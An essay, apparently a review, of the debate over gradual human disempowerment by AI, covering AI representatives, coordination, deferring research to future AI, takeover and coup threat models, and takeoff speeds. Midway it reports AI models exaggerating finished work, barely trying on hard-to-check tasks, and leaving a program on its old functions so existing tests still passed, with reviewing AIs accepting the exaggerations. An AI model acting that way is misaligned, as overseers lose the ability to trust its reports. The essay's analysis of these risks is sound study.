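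A commenter on Greenblatt's list of mitigations thought governments would corrupt the AI representatives. Somebody has to train the representatives to be loyal to their users and pay for the computing power of people who no longer earn anything. If a government did this, it might require every representative to put the law first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter replied that the people in power aren't a single group. Some factions would try to corrupt such a system while others tried to protect it, and having several groups with powerful AI might make it more stable.

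The first commenter also asked what a representative could do for a menial worker hopelessly outclassed by robots, who would have nothing left to bargain with, however good the advice. Greenblatt had specified that people would need representatives before they were disempowered, to help them use the power they currently have. The worker still has a vote, and can still strike until the robots arrive. The commenter doubted that having representatives early would help, because until AI is good enough to make its user's skill irrelevant, large companies and government departments will use it far more effectively than an ordinary person.

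Greenblatt's proposal requires representatives to be competitive as well as loyal. In his reply, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) disputes that they would be competitive. He supposes, for illustration, that individual humans have 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%, and that each person then receives an AI loyal to them personally. If corporations and states don't get their own AI, he argues, someone has to explain what stops them. If they do, they can spend much more on computing power than a citizen can, and their AI will be more capable.

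Large companies can already hire better lawyers than most people who sue them. Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap, because a company's lawyers are human today, and one clever person can sometimes outsmart them. Someone with a cheap model would find it harder to outsmart a company running the strongest available model with as much computing power as it can use.

Kulveit adds that corporations are poorly suited to human brains. A company must spread its thinking across many employees, which loses information and slows decisions. AI could remove this handicap, which individuals don't have because each person's brain is already good at being that person. He bets that it would be easier to "upload" Google than to upload a person. This is his strongest argument, because it explains how giving everyone AI could favour organizations even if everyone's AI were equally good.

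Kulveit says he doesn't know how much a difference in cognitive power changes the outcome of a negotiation. ACS, his research group, tried to find out by having AI systems bargain with one another and look for compromises, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. The effect probably depends on what people are negotiating about. A brilliant negotiator gains little when selling a car whose market price both sides know, but may gain a lot in a lawsuit with a million pages of documents. If most important dealings are like the car sale, a moderately capable representative would be good enough.

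A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders. Kulveit's example doesn't explain this. If a company's AI serves its owners and defeats an ordinary person in court, power moves from that person to the owners.

People might also be technically able to act but find the consequences too damaging. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) summarizes a research project that Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and Duvenaud mentored. It defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing any meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilization. This could happen while people can still switch AI off, for instance if a shutdown would do too much damage or if using a human veto would make people uncompetitive. For example, officials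 might learn that the AI running a country's hospitals and power grid was slowly taking over their decisions. If patients would die on the first day of a shutdown, the officials might believe the warning and still leave the system on.

### Will enough others act too?

Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy for the people at the top if they had truthful AI, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and AI could help the leaders find and keep agreements. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he says the situation is very likely a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side in a prisoner's dilemma gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Repetition makes cooperation possible because a side that cheats can expect retaliation.

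Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both keep an agreement to limit what they hand over to AI, and 1 a year if neither does. A company that breaks the agreement alone earns 5 that year, but its rival then abandons the limit permanently and both earn 1 a year from then on. If each company values every year's earnings at a fraction *w* of the previous year's, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and breaking it is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). The agreement holds as long as *w* is at least one half.

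Truthful AI could make such agreements easier to keep. If it detected cheating within days, a company that cheated would gain little before its rival responded. But the threat of retaliation deters a company only if it expects the competition to continue, and its managers might think that a year's lead would be enough to win outright.

Coordination also gets harder as the number of leaders grows. If an agreement needs every leader to join, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, it will succeed about 73% of the time with three leaders and 12% of the time with twenty. The concentration of power that Davidson expects would therefore make coordination easier, but most people would already have lost their power, and an agreement among three leaders would mainly protect those three.

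Davidson suggested several ways coordination could fail. One country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its training data and code. The second country refuses because it fears the inspecting AI will pass on its secrets, and it can't trust that AI without inspecting it first. A binding promise might also require both countries to hand full military power to AI, which they may be unwilling to do. Some leaders may reject a deal that benefits both sides because they think the other side's ideology is evil or can't forgive what it has done.

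One of the paper's authors added that people who cooperate have to divide the gains, and there is usually no clearly correct way to do it. Suppose two AI companies agree that both would be safer if they slowed down. The leading company wants to keep its lead, while the other wants to catch up first. Even if their advisers describe every possible agreement, the companies can still disagree about which is fair. Davidson found it puzzling that people would never manage to bring AI back under control if the AI wasn't seeking power. Leaders who fail to agree one year can try again the next, so the difficulties he and the author describe would have to last until people had lost the ability to change course.

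Coordination could also fail because well-informed people prefer the risk. Davidson considers a group that accepts a deal that raises its relative status by 5% over the next 20 years but raises the chance of doom after that by 1 percentage point. If twenty rival groups each accepted such a deal, their gains in relative status would largely cancel out, but the added risks, if independent, would come to about 18%. This could happen even if every group's AI had explained it accurately. Davidson thinks most people would refuse the deal, because they would expect to live for a very long time and wouldn't accept a risk of death once they were sure of an excellent life.

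A commenter on the paper reasoned from the strategy-stealing argument that people who heeded their AI's warnings would keep their influence, while those who ignored them would lose it. If only 1% listened, humans who acted wisely would together have a hundredth of the influence they might have had. The loss would be severe, but it would happen only once, and the people who listened could help others do the same.

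Byrnes answered that some problems require almost everyone to choose well. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty to stop a race towards weaker oversight, and the other half think this is stupid, the race continues. He made the same point about Christiano's well-run companies. It isn't enough for a few shareholders to prefer the long term and the truth, because the other companies can keep competing. This reply works for problems that a minority can cause for everybody, but not for private wealth, which a careful person can look after whatever other people do.

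A commenter compared the situation to climate change, where governments still do too little despite a detailed scientific consensus about the consequences. Another participant thought the commenter was exaggerating how alarming the official reports are, and asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so hard. Climate policy at least suggests that governments can have accurate warnings and still do much less than they should. Greenblatt expects this to change when the damage becomes extreme. He doubts, for example, that people would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry was literally boiling the oceans. But a gradual loss of influence might never produce such an obvious sign of danger.

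### Does it get easier to cooperate as everyone gets smarter?

Duvenaud thinks this question is at the centre of the disagreement. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he asks whether collective action becomes easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent. He gives the example of diplomats, who may understand an arms race perfectly and still fail to stop it because each serves a government that is afraid of falling behind. He also imagines monkeys with human advocates. The advocates would be much more intelligent than the monkeys, but the people who wanted to cut down the monkeys' forest would be just as intelligent as the advocates and would have more to offer.

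The example of the diplomats also gives some reason for hope. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and to let each other's inspectors check. Greater intelligence helps people discover agreements like this and catch anyone who breaks them, but it also helps cheaters hide and gives rivals new things to compete over. Coordination will get easier if AI improves inspection faster than concealment, so researchers could learn something about Duvenaud's question by comparing how fast each improves.

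The case of the monkeys is harder for the critics to answer, because an advocate's intelligence can't fully make up for a client having nothing that others want and no way to threaten them. Human advocates have won protection for some animals, but only because enough humans cared about the animals themselves. People with AI representatives would start in a much better position than monkeys, since they own property and make the laws. But this would help them later only if they used it to secure rights that didn't depend on their being useful.

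Loyal AI representatives may even increase some kinds of conflict. Duvenaud expects that if people's only income came from the government, many would feel forced to become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to give their group more would be the only way to get ahead. Each group's AI would help it demand a larger share. Even if every AI were perfectly aligned with its users, together they could spend a great deal of effort on redistributing the money without increasing the total.

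In the discussion under the paper, Duvenaud said the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. If it is easy, people might be fine, but if it is hard, they might see the danger and still fail to avoid it. He imagined a government using a slightly superhuman AI internally. Officials disagree about whether its instructions should emphasize world peace or put the country first, so it receives a muddled mixture of both. They never settle the disagreement, and rival factions keep trying to edit the instructions. The AI never manages to arrange global cooperation. It ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else permanently loses their influence.

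Kulveit thinks corporations would coordinate better than individuals even if everyone's AI were equally capable. A company can design its systems to share information and pursue one strategy, whereas a million citizens' AI representatives would have a million sets of goals. A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replied that representatives whose users shared some values could coordinate far better than human negotiators do, which would reduce the companies' advantage. Trade unions and political parties already let people with different lives act together on a few shared interests. Loyal AI could make such groups much easier to form and find allies that people would never have found themselves.

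Another commenter proposed a government-run system that would give every citizen an equally powerful AI, which they could customize to their values. These AIs would represent the citizens in debates under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. The commenter thought this could work only if the government banned the unregulated alternative, in which wealthy people buy smarter AI and reckless people let theirs act with less oversight.

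Kulveit also concludes that technology alone won't be enough. He considers AI representatives worth having, and his paper recommended something similar, but he thinks people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. This leaves him open to his own complaint about shell games. His answer is more convincing if citizens build such a state while officials still need their work and taxes, which would require them to act on a warning well before they felt the harm.

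## Can the problem wait for future AI to solve?

To act before they feel the harm, people need to know what to do, and nobody has a detailed answer yet. Davidson suggests leaving much of the work of finding one for later. He considers takeovers and coups urgent because people may not notice them until it is too late, and because powerful AI systems or humans would resist any attempt to stop them. He thinks a gradual loss of influence would give people time to study it with the help of powerful AI.

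Greenblatt says something similar in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He thinks "civilizational alignment", roughly the problem of keeping a whole society working for its people, is relatively hard to study. But he expects that AI advisers loyal to individuals could study it as needed, with many people pooling money to fund the research.

### The case for waiting

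Written out as an argument, the case has five premises:

1. People will see their influence declining, and the decline will be slow enough for them to respond.
2. Researchers will understand the problem much better once it has begun.
3. If developers solve alignment, AI will do the research well and cheaply.
4. People will still want to carry out what the research recommends, and will still have the power to do it.
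5. If developers don't solve alignment, misaligned AI will take control anyway, so earlier research on gradual disempowerment will have achieved nothing.

If all five premises are true, today's research on gradual disempowerment makes little difference, whether or not developers solve alignment. Most of this argument comes from Davidson. The premise about wasted work is stronger than anything he claims, but it fits Greenblatt's view that misalignment will probably disempower everyone.

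The premise about understanding has some support from people who take the danger seriously. One of them, replying to Davidson, relayed a description of the worry as "indefinite pessimism". The worry offers a robust reason to expect trouble but no account of what form it will take, which makes a remedy hard to design.

AI labour is also growing quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the effective cognitive labour of AI models was increasing more than twentyfold each year. At that rate, a project needing all of one year's AI labour would need about one four-hundredth of the AI labour available two years later.

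Suppose developers have a 70% chance of solving alignment and, if they do, AI has a 90% chance of solving gradual disempowerment without any early work. Early work could then matter in only 7% of futures. If AI's chance of success were 60%, the figure would rise to 28%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the chance that early work matters depends on what later AI could do and whether people could use it.

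The premise about wasted work is the weakest because it assumes that alignment either succeeds or fails completely. AI could also stay somewhat misaligned, which is Davidson's middle condition. In that case, nobody has seized control and institutions still matter. If a government's AI slightly exaggerated how well the government's policies were working, a law requiring independent audits could do a lot of good.

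### Will people see it happening?

In an exchange with Davidson, one of the paper's authors said that the problem is already happening, and gave the race between AI developers as an example. Davidson agreed that the problem will be worth working on while it is happening, so if the author is right, Davidson's own reasoning implies that work should start now. Neither of them offered a measurement that would settle whether the problem has begun.

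Some of the decline may also be hard to see. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. When they delegate, they usually hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that built their judgment. Their reviews can still sound competent long after the people writing them have lost the ability to do the work.

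A tax inspector who has approved AI-prepared assessments for ten years might no longer be able to prepare a complicated one alone, even though the signatures, comments and occasional rejections look the same as before. A government that counted signatures would conclude that people were still in charge. To detect the loss of skill, it would have to test inspectors without AI and compare the results with those of an earlier test.

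### Who will direct the stronger AI?

Kulveit replies that weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that decide what stronger AI is used for. Even if the stronger AI is brilliant at research, he argues, the people and organizations directing it will no longer want what people want today.

For example, a health ministry might buy a mediocre AI system to draft its policies. The system is good at reducing waiting times, which are easy to measure, so the ministry promotes officials who care about waiting times and stops replacing officials who argued about anything else when they leave. Five years later, the ministry buys a far better system and has to specify its goals. The new system could work out how to keep patients involved in decisions about their care, but nobody left in the ministry thinks to ask it to do that.

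Greenblatt hopes for the opposite chain of events. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI that is aligned, wise and competent enough makes its successors more so. He thinks there is a greater than 90% chance that AI with a good enough start would manage the risks, even if it were only about a month ahead of outside threats. But he isn't sure how easy that start is to get. Kulveit argues that institutions form a chain too, and a bad start could carry forward in the same way.

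Institutions sometimes correct themselves, and stronger AI might convince someone in authority that a ministry has gone wrong. Kulveit's argument is therefore much more convincing if weak AI has many years to reshape institutions before strong AI arrives.

The technology may also depend on early choices. Laine, replying to Greenblatt's post on mitigations, guessed that the race towards AI agents with general human-level ability is closer to 50% than 5% dependent on culture and chance. He thought culture and chance matter especially for less technical inventions, such as ways for people to work with machines, and suggested that computer interfaces would be meaningfully worse if Steve Jobs had never lived. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that more than 99% of AI's value comes from replacing people outright, so developers would have ended up pursuing it whatever anyone believed.

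Even if the commenter is right about technology, the same argument doesn't apply to laws and constitutions. The US Constitution, written in 1787, gives every state the same number of senators, and no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, but Wyoming has no reason to agree to a change. Better political science wouldn't help, because the people who benefit from the rule can block its repeal.

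Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will lead in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that deals to share power after advanced AI arrives must be made before the period of very rapid progress, and that slow-moving institutions must be reformed before then too. Two countries with even chances of leading in AI might both agree that the winner will share the benefits. Once one is clearly ahead, it gives up much more by signing. The paper also predicts that governments will soon decide who has rights over asteroid mining, which could set a precedent for dividing far larger resources in space.

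The best reason not to postpone everything is that future AI couldn't restore the uncertainty that made both sides willing to sign a power-sharing treaty, although it could write a better treaty than anyone can now.

### Will AI be good at this kind of research?

Laine also doubted the premise that AI would be much help with research on civilizational alignment. He said it was unclear whether AI that could steadily improve its scores on machine-learning tests would do "non-fake work" on such questions.

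In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why one of the two abilities might develop without the other. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because people who train AI on their own judgments will teach it their mistakes.

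AI has done extraordinarily well on tasks with clearly checkable results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after a computer had checked every step. AI has also done well at alignment research when someone could score the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes nine copies of Claude working in parallel on a training method. A method scored 1 if it worked as well as training on correct answers, and the copies scored far higher than a baseline that human researchers had tuned.

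Progress on difficult fuzzy tasks has been much slower. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent a good part of 2025 on them without getting very far. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so they are poor practice for fuzzy tasks that do benefit from it.

Greenblatt himself supplies some of the strongest evidence against easily deferring the problem to future AI. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports on months of work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On conceptual and writing tasks that were very hard to check, the models seemed to him to "barely try at all". On other large projects, they often exaggerated what they had finished. He once asked for a major change to how a program ran, and the AI rewrote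 most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed.

He thought there was about a 70% chance that such behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on the kinds of task he was giving AI. But he thought it would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. Most questions about how a society should govern itself fit that description. Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but the second AI sometimes accepted the first one's exaggerations.

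This was one person's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he was deliberately pushing them to their limits. More recent evidence is more encouraging. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested models on philosophical argument, logical consistency and decision theory in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. The researchers estimate that a perfect performance would score about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy, so Opus 5 reached about four-fifths of that maximum. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024 with no sign of slowing.

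In the largest part of the index, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. One researcher rated nearly all of them, and a model scores well if its ratings match the human ones. This is a reasonable test of whether AI can recognize a good argument, but a model could pass it without being able to propose a good reform or predict how a civil service would respond to one. The logic test has a similar limit, since a consistent set of beliefs can still be false.

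The gap between crisp and fuzzy work is real, but it may close within a few years. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that automating this part could help with the conceptual part. The same could be true of gradual disempowerment. AI could soon run surveys, analyse government records and simulate negotiations, which would leave fewer purely conceptual questions to argue about.

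Even so, the results could mislead people. Bowkis and colleagues warn that studies by copies of one AI may share the same mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that citizens still control their government. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. If their errors all come from the same faulty assumption, the chance is still 20%, and repeating the study makes people more confident in the conclusion without making it more reliable.

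Science usually recovers from such mistakes because someone eventually runs an experiment that exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experiments correct mistakes less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Mistakes are probably even harder to correct in research on political institutions, because a reform can take decades to show its effects and researchers can't rerun a country's history without it.

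Supporters of waiting reply that alignment also involves difficult, fuzzy questions, so if developers have solved it, AI may well be good at such questions. If AI stays bad at them, alignment will probably fail, which would be a more urgent problem. This argument is persuasive for very advanced AI, which Greenblatt thinks nobody could align without a great deal of research that humans can't judge. It is less persuasive for the years before that, when AI might be well behaved enough to run much of the economy but still give shallow advice about where the economy is heading.

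Those years could be important because of the order in which AI acquires skills. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI is especially good at AI research, which is "pretty verifiable" and which companies are trying hard to automate. If AI can speed up its own development before it can do good research on institutions, the problem will for a time grow faster than the ability to study it.

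### Will people still be able to use the answer?

A good solution doesn't help people who can't put it into practice. For example, a village that owns the only suitable site for a dam can demand a share of the revenue while the power company still needs the land. If the village sells the site and waits until the dam is running to commission a study of fair revenue sharing, the company can ignore the study, however good it is.

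Greenblatt accepts much of this. He thinks people should negotiate while they still have power, and says it is "somewhat unclear" whether good AI advisers will arrive before much of the disempowerment has happened. This is in tension with leaving the research to those advisers. He could reply that people need only keep their votes, property and loyal AI in the meantime, and can work out the details later. That plan is sensible, but it still requires people to work on keeping those things before the advisers arrive.

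Davidson expects everyone to have an enormous incentive to find a solution if all humans are about to lose everything. But an incentive doesn't give people the power to act on it. The villagers' incentive is greatest after they have sold the land, when they have less leverage. His point works best for presidents and the heads of AI companies, who would probably still be able to act. For most other people, waiting means trusting those leaders to act on everyone's behalf.

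The absence of an enemy is also less reassuring than Davidson suggests. Even if nobody in the gradual scenario plots against humanity, companies and agencies that profit from relying on AI will defend that reliance, just as industries usually resist regulation.

### What can wait and what can't

Detailed institutional design can mostly wait. Nobody knows yet how a parliament should supervise a tax office run by thousands of AI systems, and a proposal written now would probably rest on wrong guesses about what those systems could do. Later researchers, human or AI, will know more and be able to test many more designs. However, Laine thinks governments rarely adopt a method of coordination that nobody has tried at scale, so small trials would have to start well before anyone needed the finished version.

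The choice of whom AI systems serve can't wait in the same way, because developers make it every time they release a model. Greenblatt's plan for deferring to AI also depends on this choice. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* he says the AI should accept correction from some group of people or human-run structure, perhaps part of the US government, while humans keep control of questions such as how to govern the Earth in the long run. Someone has to choose that group or structure before the AI takes over the work. If they choose badly, the AI could follow the plan perfectly and still leave most people with no say.

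Baseline measurements can't wait either. AI in 2035 could analyse every surviving document from 2026, but it couldn't discover how well today's officials could do their jobs without AI unless someone had tested them at the time. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 already provides one baseline, because researchers can repeat it and compare the results. Even without a theory of how disempowerment would end, researchers could also record how often managers overrule AI recommendations, or how many of a ministry's essential tasks its staff could still do unaided.

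The legal status of AI is a harder question because delay has drawbacks on both sides. An essay published by Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, argues for handing major decisions to AI and calls basic political rights for AI systems one of the most promising ways to do so. It warns that digital minds may vastly outnumber humans and have no say in their own treatment. It suggests a compromise in which humans keep the resources nearest to them.

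If AI systems can be harmed, postponing their rights could be a serious injustice. But political rights would be very hard to withdraw, because the new voters could defend them. If a country with 50 million human voters gave the vote to a million AI systems, and the number of AI systems doubled every year, they would outnumber the human voters within six years. A legislature could protect AI systems from mistreatment now and put an expiry date on any law about their voting or property rights, so that people who know more can decide again later.

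Davidson would probably accept much of this division. He already thinks it is important to ask whether society will choose to give people truthful AI that represents their interests, and he is cautious about letting AI own property. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, has a section headed "Don't punt every problem to superintelligence". He might be less enthusiastic about baseline measurements, since he expects people to recognize the problem when it arrives.

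Greenblatt's list of mitigations supports the same conclusion. He ranked early AI representatives and public awareness near the top, and thought advocating redistribution and the preservation of democracy was good but probably less useful to work on now. But he could agree about which tasks are urgent and still think almost all of them matter less than preventing a takeover.

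## How much depends on the speed of AI progress?

One reason to prioritize preventing a takeover is that it may happen before gradual disempowerment does. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, misaligned AI or a small group of people could seize power while companies and governments still run much as they do today. If the same progress takes decades, firms, ministries and armies could stop needing people long before any AI is capable of seizing power.

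People's views about the speed of AI progress seem to be related to their views about the danger. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt thought raising public awareness looked especially good for anyone who expects the takeoff speeds that people worried about gradual disempowerment usually discuss. He expects a faster takeoff. Kulveit and colleagues write in their abstract that even an "incremental increase in AI capabilities" could eventually disempower humanity.

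The two camps disagree about more than how fast AI will improve, so a good forecast wouldn't be enough to end the dispute. Some of the people most worried about gradual disempowerment expect very fast progress, and slower progress wouldn't answer most of the critics' objections.

### Three lengths of time

Suppose AI can already do most human work. The takeover time is how long it then takes for misaligned AI, or a few people using AI, to seize power. The drift time is how long competition takes to remove so much of people's leverage that they can't get it back. The response time is how long people need to notice the decline and do something effective about it.

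Gradual disempowerment happens in its pure form only if drift takes less time than either a takeover or a response. If a takeover would come after 2 years, drift would take 5 and a response 6, the takeover comes first. If the takeover would instead come after 20 years, people lose their leverage a year before they are ready to defend it. If drift also takes 10 years instead of 5, they respond in time.

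Faster AI progress would probably shorten the drift time as well as the takeover time, because a company has more reason to replace its staff when the replacement is better. If both times halved, their order wouldn't change. So the argument that takeover comes first depends both on fast AI progress and on companies and governments handing over work much more slowly than AI improves.

### Can people lose their leverage in a few years?

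In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz points out that the process is gradual only compared with the usual takeover story, and that it might take just a few years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, summarized the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper as describing a process that could take 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner.

Mowshowitz also quotes davidad, an AI safety researcher, who thought in early 2025 that humanity could irrecoverably lose control within 1 to 5 years, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people. Davidad thought extinction might follow, but put it 10 to 20 years away because robots are hard to build. On this view, people could live for a decade or more after losing their last good chance to change course. Mowshowitz allows that the release of R1, a capable Chinese model that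 anyone can download, may already have ended that chance.

Gradual disempowerment can happen quickly because it doesn't require people to change how they think. If one bank replaces its human loan reviewers with AI and starts approving loans in a minute, its rivals have a few months to do the same or lose customers.

When Wiblin interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, he suggested that the delay could be longer because economists have good arguments that people can find paid work even when machines outperform them. AI might therefore have to be significantly better than humans before it causes mass unemployment. If so, AI that could seize power may exist before most people have lost their jobs, which helps the critics' case.

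Duvenaud agreed with Wiblin that this would only delay the problem. He had already argued that employing people can be more trouble than it is worth, however low the wage. Companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour, and the law forbids it. He expects people to come to see human workers the same way, as unreliable and somewhat irresponsible to involve in anything important. The argument is plausible for surgery, where a mistake can kill someone, but weaker for jobs like waiting tables, where customers may prefer a person. People could also lose influence without losing their jobs, since an army can automate its weapons while restaurants go on hiring.

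Laine, replying to Greenblatt's list of mitigations, distinguished two ways that time helps. First, society becomes more aware of the problem and works out what to do. He thinks fast takeoff destroys this benefit very quickly. Second, people can build up more power before the most extreme part of takeoff. Fast takeoff reduces this benefit less, because AI that improves faster can also help people gain power faster. For example, an organization that becomes 10% more effective every year is about 61% more effective after five years, and it loses nothing by having less time if better AI gives it the same boost in one year.

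The distinction shows which remedies a fast takeoff would rule out. A campaign that needs two elections can't finish in a year, but a tool that makes citizens more capable could still spread. However, power is relative, so if a citizens' group and the ministry it opposes both become 61% more effective, the group is no stronger relative to the ministry. Laine's second benefit therefore depends on ordinary people getting at least as much help from AI as large institutions do.

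### Drift as a cause of takeovers

Duvenaud told Wiblin that the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of power. The gradual period might last until AI runs much of the military or people have lost touch with state institutions. The faster loss could be a coup, or a strange new cartel taking over the government in a way nobody predicted. He said the paper was meant to show that humanity could end up in a similar position even without the fast ending.

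If Duvenaud is right, drift and takeover are often two stages of the same disaster. Unlike human soldiers, an automated army might obey whoever holds its passwords. Officials who no longer understand how their ministry works are less likely to notice that someone has taken control of it. Duvenaud also expects governments to keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions", which would make it harder to organize against a coup. Drift would also help a misaligned AI, which would have much less left to seize if it already ran a country's ports, payroll and police.

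Suppose a coup has a 1% chance of succeeding each year while the army depends on soldiers, and a 5% chance once the army is automated. Over ten years, automation raises the chance of a successful coup from about 10% to about 40%. These figures are invented, but they show a problem with comparing the dangers only by how they end. If we do that, we attribute the whole 40% to coups, even though three-quarters of it came from automating the army. Davidson compared outcomes, so his estimate that total disempowerment with aligned AI is ten times less likely than the alternatives doesn't include this contribution.

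Laine goes further and would count the AI-enabled coups that Davidson studies as part of the intelligence curse, since a coup is the most sudden and dramatic way the powerful could act on their reduced need for people. Davidson could agree that a reduced need for people can lead to coups without calling them part of the intelligence curse. He can also reply that the best way to stop coups is to work on them directly, for example by checking military software for hidden loyalties.

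Faster AI progress leaves less time for gradual disempowerment to make a coup or AI takeover easier. If takeoff begins next year, armies and ministries will still have nearly all their human staff, so gradual disempowerment will contribute little. If AI that can do most office work arrives ten years before AI that could overthrow a state, plotters will find the government much easier to capture. Duvenaud thinks disempowerment is already happening in a few small ways, but he gave Wiblin no estimate of how much easier this has made seizing power.

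### Fast or slow, aligned or not

The table combines takeoff speed with whether developers solve alignment. Some entries are inferences from each side's arguments about related questions.

| Takeoff and alignment | Main danger for the critics | Main danger for those worried about gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, alignment unsolved | AI takeover | AI takeover |
| Fast, alignment solved | A coup, or one company or country pulling far ahead | A coup, or a competitive handover to AI within a few years |
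| Slow, alignment unsolved | AI takeover, which can still be sudden | Gradual disempowerment, perhaps ending in a takeover |
| Slow, alignment solved | Rule by a few people, with time to prevent it | Gradual disempowerment |

The two sides agree about the first case. Mowshowitz says humanity loses if it fails at the first of his two phases, which includes solving alignment. So a reader who is confident that takeoff will be fast and alignment will fail has little reason to choose between them.

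Mowshowitz and Greenblatt disagree about both cases in which developers solve alignment. Mowshowitz regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline scenario for any world that gets through the first phase, and he makes no exception for worlds where AI improves quickly. Greenblatt doubts that all humans would lose power if alignment were solved, and his reasons don't depend on a fast takeoff. Shareholders with loyal AI would still want to keep what they own even if progress took thirty years. The disagreement is about competition and what loyal AI can do for its owner, so a better forecast of AI progress wouldn't resolve it.

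Speed matters most when developers haven't solved alignment. A slow takeoff gives somewhat misaligned AI more time to spread through the economy, though Davidson doubts that AI would stay somewhat misaligned for long. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes what could happen if it did. Many of the scenario's assumptions are optimistic: superintelligent AI is somewhat nice, experiments on weaker systems are informative, and defensive technology catches any system that tries to seize power. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority ends up in charge.

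The essay's guess is still that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years later, though it calls 80 very unrealistic. Digital minds are easy to copy and change. If even one lineage tries to acquire as much as it can, it will come to own more than the others. This does little harm while the solar system still has unclaimed resources. Once they run out, the expanding lineages have a reason to take what the slower ones have, including the Earth.

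Coordination could stop this, and according to the essay, superintelligent beings would probably try to coordinate. But minds that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people could go through many generations in a single year, so a transition that seems slow in calendar time can still leave very little time to act. If those who care about humans wait a year to agree on safeguards, they may already be outnumbered by minds that don't.

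The essay acknowledges a lot of uncertainty, and its argument needs several things to go wrong at once. Loyal AI could expand on behalf of its human owners, in which case the winning lineages would belong to people. The essay is better evidence against the idea that a smooth takeoff is automatically safe than for any particular date.

A faster takeoff also strengthens one of the critics' own arguments and weakens another. It makes a takeover more likely to come before institutions have drifted far, but it leaves people less time to notice the drift and correct it. A slower takeoff gives them more time but also lets the drift continue for longer. A critic can reasonably argue that takeover would come first in a fast takeoff and that people could correct the drift in a slow one. Both arguments are harder to make if the transition takes perhaps three to eight years. That might be long enough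 for competition to force a handover but too short for governments to understand what is happening, pass laws and see whether they work. Todd's 5 to 10 years overlaps with this range, as do some of the more cautious takeoff forecasts.

### How fast is AI progress now?

The best-known fast-takeoff scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027.

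Ten months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), in which the two graded their own predictions, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of a takeoff was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

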